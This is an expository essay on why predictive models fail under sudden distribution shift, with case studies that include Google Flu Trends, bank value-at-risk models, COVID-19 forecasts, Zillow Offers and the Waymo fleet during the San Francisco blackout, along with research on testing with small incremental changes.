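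Google released a new model in September 2009 that used about 160 queries, most of them more directly about flu. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.945, but its training data included that wave, so this wasn't a *backtest*, a test that runs a model over past data as if the data were arriving live. Later seasons provide fairer evidence. The model followed the autumn wave closely at the national level, though it underestimated the wave's size by about a quarter, and it did fairly well nationally in the next two, milder seasons. But it overestimated the size of the winter 2012–13 epidemic by a factor of 2.7, so retraining on one break had not prepared it for a different one. Olson and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have prompted extra searches that winter.

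### Bank risk models in 2007 and 2008

Banks also forecast every day how much they could lose. A bank's *value at risk* is the amount its losses should exceed on only a small share of days, here 1%, or two to three of the about 250 trading days in a year.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared these limits with actual daily results at five large American banks. Before June 2007, losses at the four banks with enough data exceeded the limits on 0% to 0.4% of days, so the limits were too cautious. From June 2007, losses at the five banks exceeded them on 2.7% to 10% of days, and the highest rate amounts to about 25 days a year.

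Three of the five banks used *historical simulation*. The bank calculates what its current investments would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years, and sets the limit at the worst 1% of those results. On average the banks used about three years of history, or 750 days, which would put the limit near the eighth-worst day. After a month of crisis, only about 21 of the 750 days would come from the new conditions. The grocery shop that retrained every night on 90 days of orders had the same problem. The banks also added new market data with an average delay of about a month.

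The average daily result fell at most of the banks, but the limits were wrong mainly because results became more spread out. At one bank the standard deviation more than tripled. The logic of a location shift still applies to the size of the daily swings, whose average jumped and stayed high.

O'Brien and Szerszen tested a faster method, GARCH, on the banks' own profits and losses. It updates its estimate of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) every day:

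tomorrow's variance = constant + b₁ × today's variance + b₂ × (today's surprise)²

A single bad day therefore raises the limit at once. In the calm period, GARCH limits failed on 0.9% of days on average, almost exactly the intended rate. In the crisis they still failed too often, but less often than the banks' limits, and the failures did not come in clusters. However, one extreme day could push the limit far too high for the days that followed.

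Three of the banks nearly doubled or more than doubled their average limits, and exceeded them on 2.7% to 4% of days. The other two raised their limits very slowly despite continuing losses. The choice of method doesn't explain the difference, because two of the three better banks also used historical simulation.

Over the calm and crisis periods combined, the failure rate at all but one of the banks was not significantly different from 1%. A test that looked only at the overall rate would have passed them, although nearly all the failures happened in the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that the limits were too cautious again after the crisis. The 2014 paper recommends adding stress exercises, which don't depend on recent history in the same way.

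### Epidemics at turning points

If cases in an epidemic double every week, from 100 to 200 to 400, a forecast that repeats last week's number is always half the true number. A forecast that repeats last week's growth rate is right for as long as the doubling continues, but it predicts 800 cases in the week when they level off at 400. Each method assumes that something stays constant, either the number of cases or their growth rate, and the growth rate changes at a turning point.

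During Covid-19, dozens of American teams submitted weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of these forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead. They compared them with a baseline that used last week's case count as its central forecast and past errors to set the range around it. The score rewarded narrow ranges and penalised those that missed the true number. At state level, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline, although the paper's abstract reports that most forecasts did. At national level, 11 teams beat it.

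The COVID-19 case forecasts were worst when cases were changing fast. Teams generally predicted too few cases as a wave grew and too many as it shrank. Their 95% ranges contained the reported number less than half the time in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the reported number fell outside the 95% range in most places, even for forecasts one week ahead.

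The baseline's flat forecast couldn't anticipate a wave. Lopez and colleagues explain that it beat most teams during rises and falls only because its ranges were wider, so the teams' main weakness was overconfidence. Two forecasts did better than the baseline in every phase. One was the Hub's ensemble, which took the median of all the teams' forecasts. The other, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine learning models with weights that its team chose by hand each week. Its 95% ranges were also close to accurate, but the team stopped submitting in June 2021, so it was never tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

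Forecasts of deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases, and most teams beat the baseline when forecasting deaths. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so forecasters could use case numbers to see a turn in deaths coming, but they had no similar early signal for cases. Also, only three of the 26 models assumed that social distancing and similar habits would change during the forecast period.

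Human forecasters have also failed at turning points. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, both human forecasters and the combined models overshot the peak of July 2021 and predicted far too many cases for the next three weeks. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, which covers American forecasts of hospital admissions for flu, gives one hint that human judgement can help. While admissions were rising and peaking in late 2022, only one entry, based on human judgement, had 95% ranges that contained the true number more than 80% of the time. But that team submitted too few forecasts for the full-season comparison, so its result could be luck.

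### Was Zillow's price model to blame?

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. Profit depended on predicting what a home would sell for some months later. In the third quarter of 2021, the company bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

In November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for every home it bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. The division lost $422 million before tax, and the company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mostly on homes it had not finished buying. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

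Zillow's algorithm may be only partly to blame for this failure, although the case has become a standard example of an algorithm that failed. In *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), a judge summarises the allegations of investors who are suing the company. According to the investors, Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind its competitors. Its offers had been based on an algorithm and the views of human pricing analysts. To buy faster, the company launched "Project Ketchup", which put "overlays" on top of the algorithm's prices. If the investors are right, managers overrode a model whose offers were too low to meet their targets, and the company then overpaid. The court has not yet decided the case, and the trial is set for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026).

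Other decisions made any pricing error more expensive. Zillow didn't have enough capacity to renovate and resell its homes on time, so it held them for longer and had to forecast further ahead. It was also buying three homes for every one it sold. Zillow found out whether a purchase price was right only when it sold the home, and this label delay meant that it could commit to thousands of purchases before it learned about its mistakes. Sellers also accept high offers more readily than low ones, so even if a model's errors average zero, a company using it will tend to buy the homes it overvalues. Zillow also said it was closing the business because it would need too much capital to become consistently profitable, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

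The published losses don't separate these causes. Separating them would require comparing the algorithm's prices, before any overlays, with what the homes later sold for.

### Do large pretrained models cope better?

Since about 2023, researchers have built *time-series foundation models*, large networks that train once on a huge collection of series from many fields. Such a model can forecast a series outside that collection from the series' recent history, with no further training. These models do well on average. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reviews results from the GIFT-Eval benchmark in which each of three pretrained models beat every statistical and neural method listed. *$t_0$* (2026), a report on a new time-series foundation model, notes that the best such models now beat methods that specialists have tuned to a particular task.

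These averages don't show whether pretrained models beat "same as last period" just after a break, because they mix the few periods after a break with many ordinary ones. That question is still open, but there is reason to expect some advantage, because little of the available history is relevant after a break and pretrained models are at their best when history is short. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared pretrained and classical methods on 30 datasets. On seasonal series with fewer than 700 observations for training, pretrained models were the only viable choice when less than a fifth of the history was available. As more history accumulated, classical methods overtook them on half of these datasets. But a series that has just had a break differs from a short one, because it still contains plenty of old data, which points to the wrong average.

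*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that time series foundation models are most useful when conditions change rapidly, because they can forecast immediately, without waiting for new data or retraining. A forecast that simply repeats the last period's value has the same advantage, so speed alone doesn't make the models better than this simple method.

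A pretrained model could improve the grocery shop's forecasts. Suppose that, in the many series it trained on, 60% of sudden drops were permanent and 40% reversed a week later. When orders fall from 100 to 60, the best average forecast for the next week is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76. This will be wrong whether or not the drop reverses, but its expected squared error is 384, compared with 640 for "same as last week". If orders are still at 60 a week later, the model can treat the drop as permanent and forecast 60. It would thus keep much of the stability of the shop's original model while adapting quickly. The advantage depends on how well past drops represent the new one. If nearly all the drops in training had reversed but the new one was permanent, the model would start by wrongly forecasting a recovery.

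A fair test would need breaks that happened after the model's training data ends. A model trained on series from 2020 has the Covid-19 crash in its training data, much as Google's second flu model was built with data from the first wave. Testers can also change the inputs deliberately. Some newer models also use related information, such as prices or planned promotions. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests whether they still forecast accurately when that information takes values they have not seen before.

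## Why do tests with small changes miss failures under a large one?

In an *incremental-change test*, testers change a model's conditions in small steps, or one factor at a time, and measure its performance at each step. The grocery shop could raise the share of herbs in its test orders from 20% to 25%, then to 30%, and record the accuracy each time. This kind of test takes little work, and the cause of any drop in performance is easy to find.

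Good results on small changes can be poor evidence of how a system will handle a large one. Errors may begin only beyond the last small change tested, or the system may repair itself between changes. A large change can also bring situations, relationships or combinations that none of the small ones included.

### Errors that begin at a threshold

Suppose a model sorts cases into class A and class B by a single number. Every A case is at −1, every B case is at +1, and the model puts the boundary at 0. Then a faulty sensor adds the same positive amount to every case's number.

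| Move to the right | Class A | Class B | Distance from A to the boundary | Share of A misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | on the wrong side | 100% |

A tester who tried shifts only up to 0.9 would have seen no errors and might expect none at a shift of 2, where the model misclassifies all of class A. A case's *margin* is its distance from the decision boundary, and the shift causes no error on that case until it exceeds the margin. Real cases have many different margins, so accuracy usually falls gradually as the shift grows, but it falls abruptly when many cases have about the same margin.

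Tests of image classifiers show both gradual and sudden failures. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated pictures with adjustable amounts of snow, fog, cartoon style and other changes. In one experiment, a classifier's accuracy stayed at about 95% as the weather effects increased to 1.5 on the researchers' scale, then began to fall at 2.0. In their main study of more than 40 classifiers, snow caused failures gradually, while most failures under the cartoon style came at around 1.5. One possible reason is that the classifiers can choose "comic book" as a category, so they may apply that label to any picture that looks cartoonish enough.

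Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained networks on clean images and the first noise level, then selected those that did best at level 4. With ordinary training, the best large networks scored 97.4% at level 4, 84.0% at level 5 and 54.8% at level 6. Selecting networks by their level 4 scores inflates those scores slightly, but it can hardly explain a fall of 43 percentage points over two levels. Li and colleagues also examined which parts of an image the networks used, and found that ordinary training favoured small local details. These details predict the digit well in clean images, but strong noise destroys them.

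Mild tests can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. Dünkel and colleagues made pictures look more like paintings and found that the vision transformer (ViT) did better than other types of network when the change was small, but worse when it was large. For some other kinds of change, the ranking stayed the same however large the change was.

A test that increases the change in small steps would still find the threshold if it continued to the full size of the expected change. The largest change tested matters more than the size of each step, unless the model retrains during the test.

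### Repairs between the steps

If the true outcomes arrive too late to help, developers can use *self-training*, in which the model labels the new cases and retrains on its own labels.

Suppose the classes start again at −1 and +1, but both move right by only 0.5. Class A is now at −0.5 and class B at 1.5, so the old boundary at 0 still separates them and the model labels every example correctly. Retraining on these labels moves the boundary to the midpoint, 0.5, which restores the margin to 1. After four rounds of moving and retraining, the classes are at 1 and 3, the boundary is at 2, and the model has made no errors.

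If the same move of 2 comes all at once, both classes end up to the right of the old boundary. The model labels every case B, and retraining on those labels reinforces the mistake. The final data are the same whether the move is gradual or sudden, but a system that would score perfectly on an incremental test with retraining fails on half the cases after the sudden one.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a theorem about when this kind of repair works. It concerns linear models, which add up weighted inputs to get a score. Each case has a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the case is on the correct side of the boundary by at least the full margin, 1 if it is on the wrong side, and in between if it is on the correct side but too close. After one step and one round of self-training, with probability at least 1 − δ,

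new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n

where

- ρ is the size of the step, meaning the furthest that any case has to move when each class moves to its new position
- 1/R is the margin that the model tries to keep
- α* is the lowest loss that any model of this type could reach on the new data
- n is the number of unlabelled new cases, and B limits the typical size of the inputs.

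The theorem requires each step to be smaller than the margin (ρ < 1/R) and the share of each class to stay the same. In the example, the margin is 1, so a step of 0.5 multiplies the old loss by at most 4. This bound rises to 20 for a step of 0.9 and grows without limit as the step approaches 1. The example starts with a loss of zero and its classes remain perfectly separable, so with unlimited data the loss stays at zero.

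A model that starts with some loss has a much weaker guarantee, because the factor applies again at every step and the bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. With steps of 0.5, an initial loss of 1% could grow to 4%, 16% and 64%, even ignoring the other terms. After the fourth step, the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

In experiments, self-training did far better than this worst case. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to classify American high-school portraits by gender, using photographs from 1905 to 1935. It correctly classified 98% of other photographs from those years but only 75% of those from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training in date order, first on 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between and then on the later ones, raised it to 84%. Pooling the same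 unlabelled photographs and ignoring their order raised it to only 79%, so most of the gain came from training in date order.

The difference was larger for images of digits that rotated gradually from upright to about 60 degrees. Direct self-training reached 33%, and gradual self-training reached 88%.

A slow change helps only if the individual cases change slowly. In another version of the digit experiment, Kumar and colleagues started with nearly upright digits and at each step replaced a twentieth of them with digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training then reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as direct self-training. The overall mix changed gradually, but every digit was either nearly upright or turned by at least 55 degrees, so there were no intermediate cases to learn from.

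Other researchers later replaced the exponential bound. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, noted that a fairly large number of steps helps in practice, while the 2020 bound implied that more steps make things worse. They proved that the final error is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

where ε₀ is the initial error, T the number of steps, Δ the average distance between one step's data and the next, and n the number of cases per step. O and Õ mean "up to constant factors" and "up to constant and logarithmic factors". The error now adds up from step to step instead of multiplying, and the result covers many more types of model and loss.

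The new bound is better for long sequences but doesn't account for the example with two classes, because TΔ, the total length of the path, is 2 for both four moves of 0.5 and a single move of 2. The 2020 theorem distinguishes these cases because it has a condition on the size of each step.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the later theory to design a possible fix for large gaps. The method generates artificial data between the old and new distributions, and the model self-trains on it step by step. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than ordinary gradual self-training, especially when real intermediate data were scarce. But the method needs unlabelled data from after the change, so it can't prevent the first errors that come after it.

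### Situations missing from the old data

Testers can also simulate a change by reweighting old data. To simulate a surge in herb orders, the shop counts each herb order 2.5 times and each pasta order 0.625 times. Herbs then make up half of the test orders instead of 20%, and the test gives the correct accuracy of 82.5%.

Each weight is the new frequency of a case divided by its old frequency. Rationed pasta has an old frequency of zero, so no weight can represent it. The shop could reweight its records in many small steps and still never include a rationed packet. Kumar and colleagues point out that even when the old and new data overlap, the weights often grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A few unusual old cases may then determine the test's result.

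Researchers can test how a model handles unfamiliar situations by keeping some situations out of its training data. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this for models that predict where road users will go next, using about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes. In one test, they held out the 15% of scenes with the most "background" road users, whose movements don't affect the car making the predictions. They also deleted the background road users from those scenes, which ideally wouldn't change the predictions for that car.

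When the researchers held out unusual scenes, the Wayformer model's average error in predicted end position (taking the best of six guesses) rose from 2.43 to 2.94 metres. When they held out random scenes instead, it rose only from 2.31 to 2.33 metres. Across all five models, the average increase was 21% for the unusual scenes and 0.6% for the random ones, so an ordinary random test would have missed nearly all of the added error. Some of that error may have arisen because the unusual scenes were harder, not because they were unfamiliar. The collision rate, however, fell by 22%, probably because there were fewer road users to hit.

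Researchers who study extreme weather run similar tests by keeping the strongest storms out of a model's training data.

Methods designed to make models robust can have the same weakness. *Anchor regression* and DRIG, for example, protect a model against the kinds of change it saw in training. In experiments on gene data, *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) found that these methods performed best when the test changed the data only in directions that had also varied in training. When some of the directions were new, both did worse than ordinary training, and their errors grew with the strength of the shift. A test limited to familiar changes would therefore favour methods that do worse under new kinds of change.

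### When the relationship changes

Testers who change a model's inputs usually keep the old outcomes, because known outcomes make the test easy to score. A noisy picture of a 3, for example, is still labelled 3. Such tests leave out concept shift, in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes. The grocery shop could test its model on every possible mix of pasta and herb orders without finding an accuracy below 70%, yet after the mill fire the model's accuracy was 46% on the same mix of orders as before.

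If only the inputs change, ordinary tests can still be informative. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared each model's accuracy on held-back data from its training distribution with its accuracy on data from another distribution. The models were usually less accurate on the new data, but by a predictable amount. When one accuracy was plotted against the other on a suitable scale, the points lay close to a straight line.

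The line fit very closely in most cases. Miller and colleagues report an R² (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) of 0.997 for 1,060 models on a re-created version of a standard test of small pictures. For 162 models trained on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, R² was 0.984 on images from 2016 to 2018. If such a line exists, the model that scores best on old data is also likely to score best after the change.

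Testers can't use the line to predict how far accuracy will fall in a crisis that hasn't happened yet, because locating it requires results from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to locate it without labels, by measuring how often different models agree with one another, but this method still requires inputs from after the change.

Sometimes accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict accuracy on new data. When Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples, those with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on samples from a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), noisy training data combined with irrelevant inputs reversed the usual pattern, so models that scored better on old data did worse on new data.

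The strongest evidence against relying on the line comes from *tabular data*, which are records with a fixed set of columns, such as census forms. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared 22 methods, each with 200 settings, on changes of place and time in real datasets. They also estimated how much of each drop in accuracy came from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. The table gives the drops and shares for their best version of one method, XGBoost, and the R² for all the methods.

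| Data | Change | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
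| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

Accuracy on the old data predicted accuracy on the new data fairly well in the two cases where covariate shift dominated, but poorly in the other five. The taxi data had the largest share of concept shift but also the highest R² of those five, so the pattern isn't smooth. The researchers chose these seven examples to cover a range of concept shifts, and created the first one artificially by changing the mix of ages.

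Concept shift was the usual cause of large drops. Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of old and new data with a drop of more than 8 points, and concept shift accounted for most of the drop in at least 80% of them (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025), a longer version of the same work, covers eight datasets and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common type, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

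The likely reason is that some inputs lack information the model needs. A photograph of a cat usually contains everything a person needs to recognise it, wherever the photograph comes from. A census form lists someone's education and job but not the state of the local economy, so the same answers can go with a high income in California and a low one in Puerto Rico. Many of the models described so far, including those for groceries, air fares and sepsis, also use such records, so good results on altered images may be a poor guide to their performance.

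Studies of tabular data disagree about whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that models with better accuracy on old data also tended to do better after a shift. How strongly the two are correlated seems to depend on which shifts the researchers include.

When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, more old data may not help much. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which examined 7,650 shifts between places, notes that the original data may reveal little about the new relationship. Liu and colleagues found that even a small amount of data from the new conditions helped a lot. Testers don't have such data before a sudden shift, so they have to make up the changed outcomes themselves.

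### Averages hide the worst month

Suppose a model is wrong in 3% of cases during 119 months and 40% during one month of crisis. If every month has the same number of cases, its average error rate over the ten years is (119 × 3% + 40%)/120, or about 3.3%. A developer who requires an average below 4% would approve it. Most bank risk models of 2008 would have passed the same way.

The average is misleading if errors do more harm when many happen close together. If every error does the same harm, the bad month accounts for only about a tenth of the total, and 3.3% is the right number to look at. But if a shop gets 40% of its stock predictions wrong for a month, many of its customers may leave for good, which they wouldn't do over 3%.

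In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that machine learning researchers rely too much on average error. They identify three kinds of averaging: testers usually give every case the same weight, ignore its context, and count all errors as equally bad. A test of a system that detects stop signs, for example, may ignore whether there are pedestrians nearby. For a self-driving car, failing to recognise a person is a much more serious error than failing to recognise a can on the road. A system with 99% accuracy can still fail dangerously in the remaining 1% of cases.

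Their criticism also applies to much of the research on distribution shift, since a test on shifted data often produces just another average. They recommend borrowing from software engineering, where testers write specific cases for rare but important situations and rank failures by severity. But somebody has to think of the right cases, and a list of cases gives no estimate of how often they will occur, so testers still need the average.

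A more modest remedy is to check whether a benchmark's overall score represents performance on the different subjects within it. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes a way to measure this.

### Changes that are harmless one at a time

Testing one factor at a time can also miss a threshold. In the example with two classes, suppose a sensor fault and a change of supplier each move every case to the right by 0.6. Either change alone leaves class A at −0.4, on the correct side of the boundary. Both together move it to 0.2, and the model misclassifies all of it.

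*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the robot benchmark with changes that begin during a task, also includes combinations of changes. Five robot-control models succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts under one change and in 87% to 99% under another. With both changes at once, they succeeded in only 9% to 13%, far below the 63% to 87% expected if the two changes had caused failures independently.

But this result may exaggerate the robots' weakness. The benchmark has eight test tasks, and five quite different models all scored close to one in eight. Perhaps combining the changes made seven tasks impossible for any robot. The benchmark's designers checked by hand that their tasks remained possible, but the checks they describe covered tasks with a single change.

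Another combination is harder to dismiss in this way. The model π₀.₅ succeeded in 94% of attempts when the instruction was reworded partway through, and it also did well after a disturbance that forced it to recover. When both happened in the same attempt, it succeeded in 17.5%.

The share of an input that changes can matter as much as the strength of the change. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) reports an experiment that added noise at ten strengths to small pictures. The classifier used TENT, a method that adapts a model to new images as they arrive. Its error rate stayed almost constant at every strength when the noise covered a small part of the picture, but with noise over a large part, performance collapsed as the strength increased. A tester who tried only small patches could have raised the noise to its maximum strength without seeing the failure.

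A system can also fail when each of its components works. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that errors may build up between connected components in ways that tests of each component alone don't reveal. The components can include people, as when many driverless cars need help from the same few operators at once.

Testers reasonably change one factor at a time because the number of combinations grows quickly. The 42 kinds of change in LIBERO-Pro2.0 give 861 possible pairs and 11,480 groups of three. Nobody can check them all by hand, so testers have to choose the most plausible combinations or use software to search for the most damaging ones.

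### When small changes do predict large ones

Tests with small changes often show that larger changes are likely to cause more errors. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) generated image datasets with shifts of increasing intensity and tested several widely used networks on them. Accuracy fell consistently as the shifts grew, starting with changes that people could barely see. A tester who measured only the mildest shifts would have known that stronger ones were likely to lower accuracy further.

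A proof by He and colleagues also gives an argument for small tests. It shows that if a model's scores and the loss change smoothly, the loss can't change by more than a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions. The failure in the two-class example looks sudden because the table counts only errors. The loss that Kumar and colleagues use also counts cases that come too close to the boundary. For class A, this loss rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 during the small moves, before there are any errors.

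Testers can therefore look for shrinking margins as well as errors. This improves the tests with little extra effort, but only if the model's scores still indicate how close it is to failing. The apparent certainty of Lee's model for shipping conditions, for instance, rose as its coverage collapsed.

The evidence on large shifts is also mixed for methods that estimate a model's accuracy without labels. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares several of these methods, one called NI became less reliable as the damage to the images increased through five levels. But many of the methods still worked on NICO++ and ObjectNet, two other image collections with strong shifts, so the size of a shift alone doesn't determine whether these methods will work.

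Most of this favourable evidence comes from images, where the correct answer usually stays the same however strong the change is. Tests with small changes are more reliable when the large change is a stronger version of the small one. We can learn much less from them about an event like the mill fire, which changes the outcomes themselves.

### What sudden-shift tests miss

Slow drift can do harm that never appears in a test with one big jump, partly because it can avoid setting off an alarm. Suppose a shop investigates whenever its AI system's accuracy falls by more than three points from one week to the next. A sudden drop of 20 points triggers an investigation, but a drop of one point a week for 20 weeks doesn't, even though accuracy ends up just as low.

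Repeated self-training can also make small errors grow. For a proof, Kumar and colleagues constructed a worst case in which the guaranteed minimum loss doubles every two steps, up to a limit of 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Starting from 1%, the loss reaches at least 32% after 12 steps and 50% after 14, although each step is small enough to satisfy the conditions of their theorem. Real results can be much better, as the portraits and rotating digits show. But Kumar and colleagues also show that a round of self-training can double a model's loss even when the data haven't changed.

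A test with a single jump wouldn't reveal either problem, because both depend on many rounds of retraining. To find them, testers have to run the full cycle of prediction and retraining over a long period and compare the results with true outcomes, not with the model's own labels.

Preparing a model for severe conditions doesn't always prepare it for mild ones either. Li and colleagues found that training on strongly shifted images sometimes protected a model against every milder version of the same shift, but in other cases it helped only a little or even made the model worse on the milder versions.

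A change during a task can be more or less damaging than the same change beforehand. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, the robot model LingBot-VA succeeded in only 6% of attempts when the camera changed before the task started, but in 61% when it changed partway through. One possible reason is that the robot had already done part of the work before the camera changed. When the designers instead moved the place where the robot had to put an object, it succeeded in 57% of attempts if the move came before the start and in 29% if it came during the task.

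## How can a fleet fail at a condition each vehicle can handle?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other cities. Its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals. But some cars stood still in the road, a few of them in the way of emergency crews, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

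The trouble came largely from a shared fallback. At a dark traffic signal, a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. One pool of workers serves the whole fleet, and that evening too many cars sent requests at once.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, says that these confirmations were adopted as a precaution in the early days of the service and had worked well in smaller outages. Those outages had in effect tested the system against incremental change, and it had passed.

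Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service. Signals began to go dark around noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 PM the company began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 PM the company suspended the service and hurried to park or recall its cars.

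Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so, people had to fetch it. Waymo points out that heavy traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour, not dark signals, caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the slow answers. The 96% is also hard to interpret, because it would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving on. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

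The city's transport agency collected reports from residents, bus drivers and emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven incidents involved buses or other public transport, with one vehicle held up for 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases where emergency workers moved its cars themselves, while the city found at least four.

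Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded as well. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. The line had already failed on a smaller scale in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

The city warns that its records can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the outage, which increased emergency calls by about 40%. The backlog of requests also didn't cause every incident. A Waymo car was already in the firefighters' way when they reached the burning substation at 2:20 PM, more than two hours before the surge.

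### How the backlog grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests its staff received or could answer, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours on average, or 200 requests an hour in total, and the staff can answer 600 an hour. If the cars ask independently, the total hardly ever exceeds 250 in an hour, so a capacity of 600 looks very safe.

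A blackout makes the cars send requests to the staff at the same time. If each car sends a little more than one an hour, the total is 900 requests an hour. The staff still answer 600 an hour, so the backlog grows by 300 an hour.

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 150 | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 300 | 30 minutes |

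If the surge ends after an hour and requests return to 200, the staff can reduce the backlog by 400 an hour and clear it in another 45 minutes. A similar lag may be one reason most of the city's reports on 20 December came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service.

Testing one car at one dark signal can't reveal this problem. The car asks for confirmation, a worker answers within seconds, and the car crosses. Testers could repeat this a thousand times, one car at a time, and record only successes. A small outage might not reveal the problem either, because the staff can keep up with 500 requests an hour.

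Waiting time gives some warning. Suppose ten workers each take a minute per request on average, and requests arrive at random. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of almost zero at 200 requests an hour, about 18 seconds at 500, and more than five minutes if demand stays at 590. Testers who recorded only whether the cars got across would miss this warning.

The example leaves out two opposing effects. A waiting car sends no new requests for help, which slows the growth of the backlog. But it also holds up the cars behind it, and the congestion can cause them to send requests too.

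### Why better cars can make the backlog worse

In February 2026, Waymo wrote to Ed Markey, a US senator investigating remote assistance, that it has about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2026). They normally answer a car's request in seconds, and in most cases the car resolves the situation itself before the answer arrives. Waymo plans staffing from past requests by city and time of day and from the mileage it expects. Requests per mile have been falling, and the company expects to adjust staffing as they fall further.

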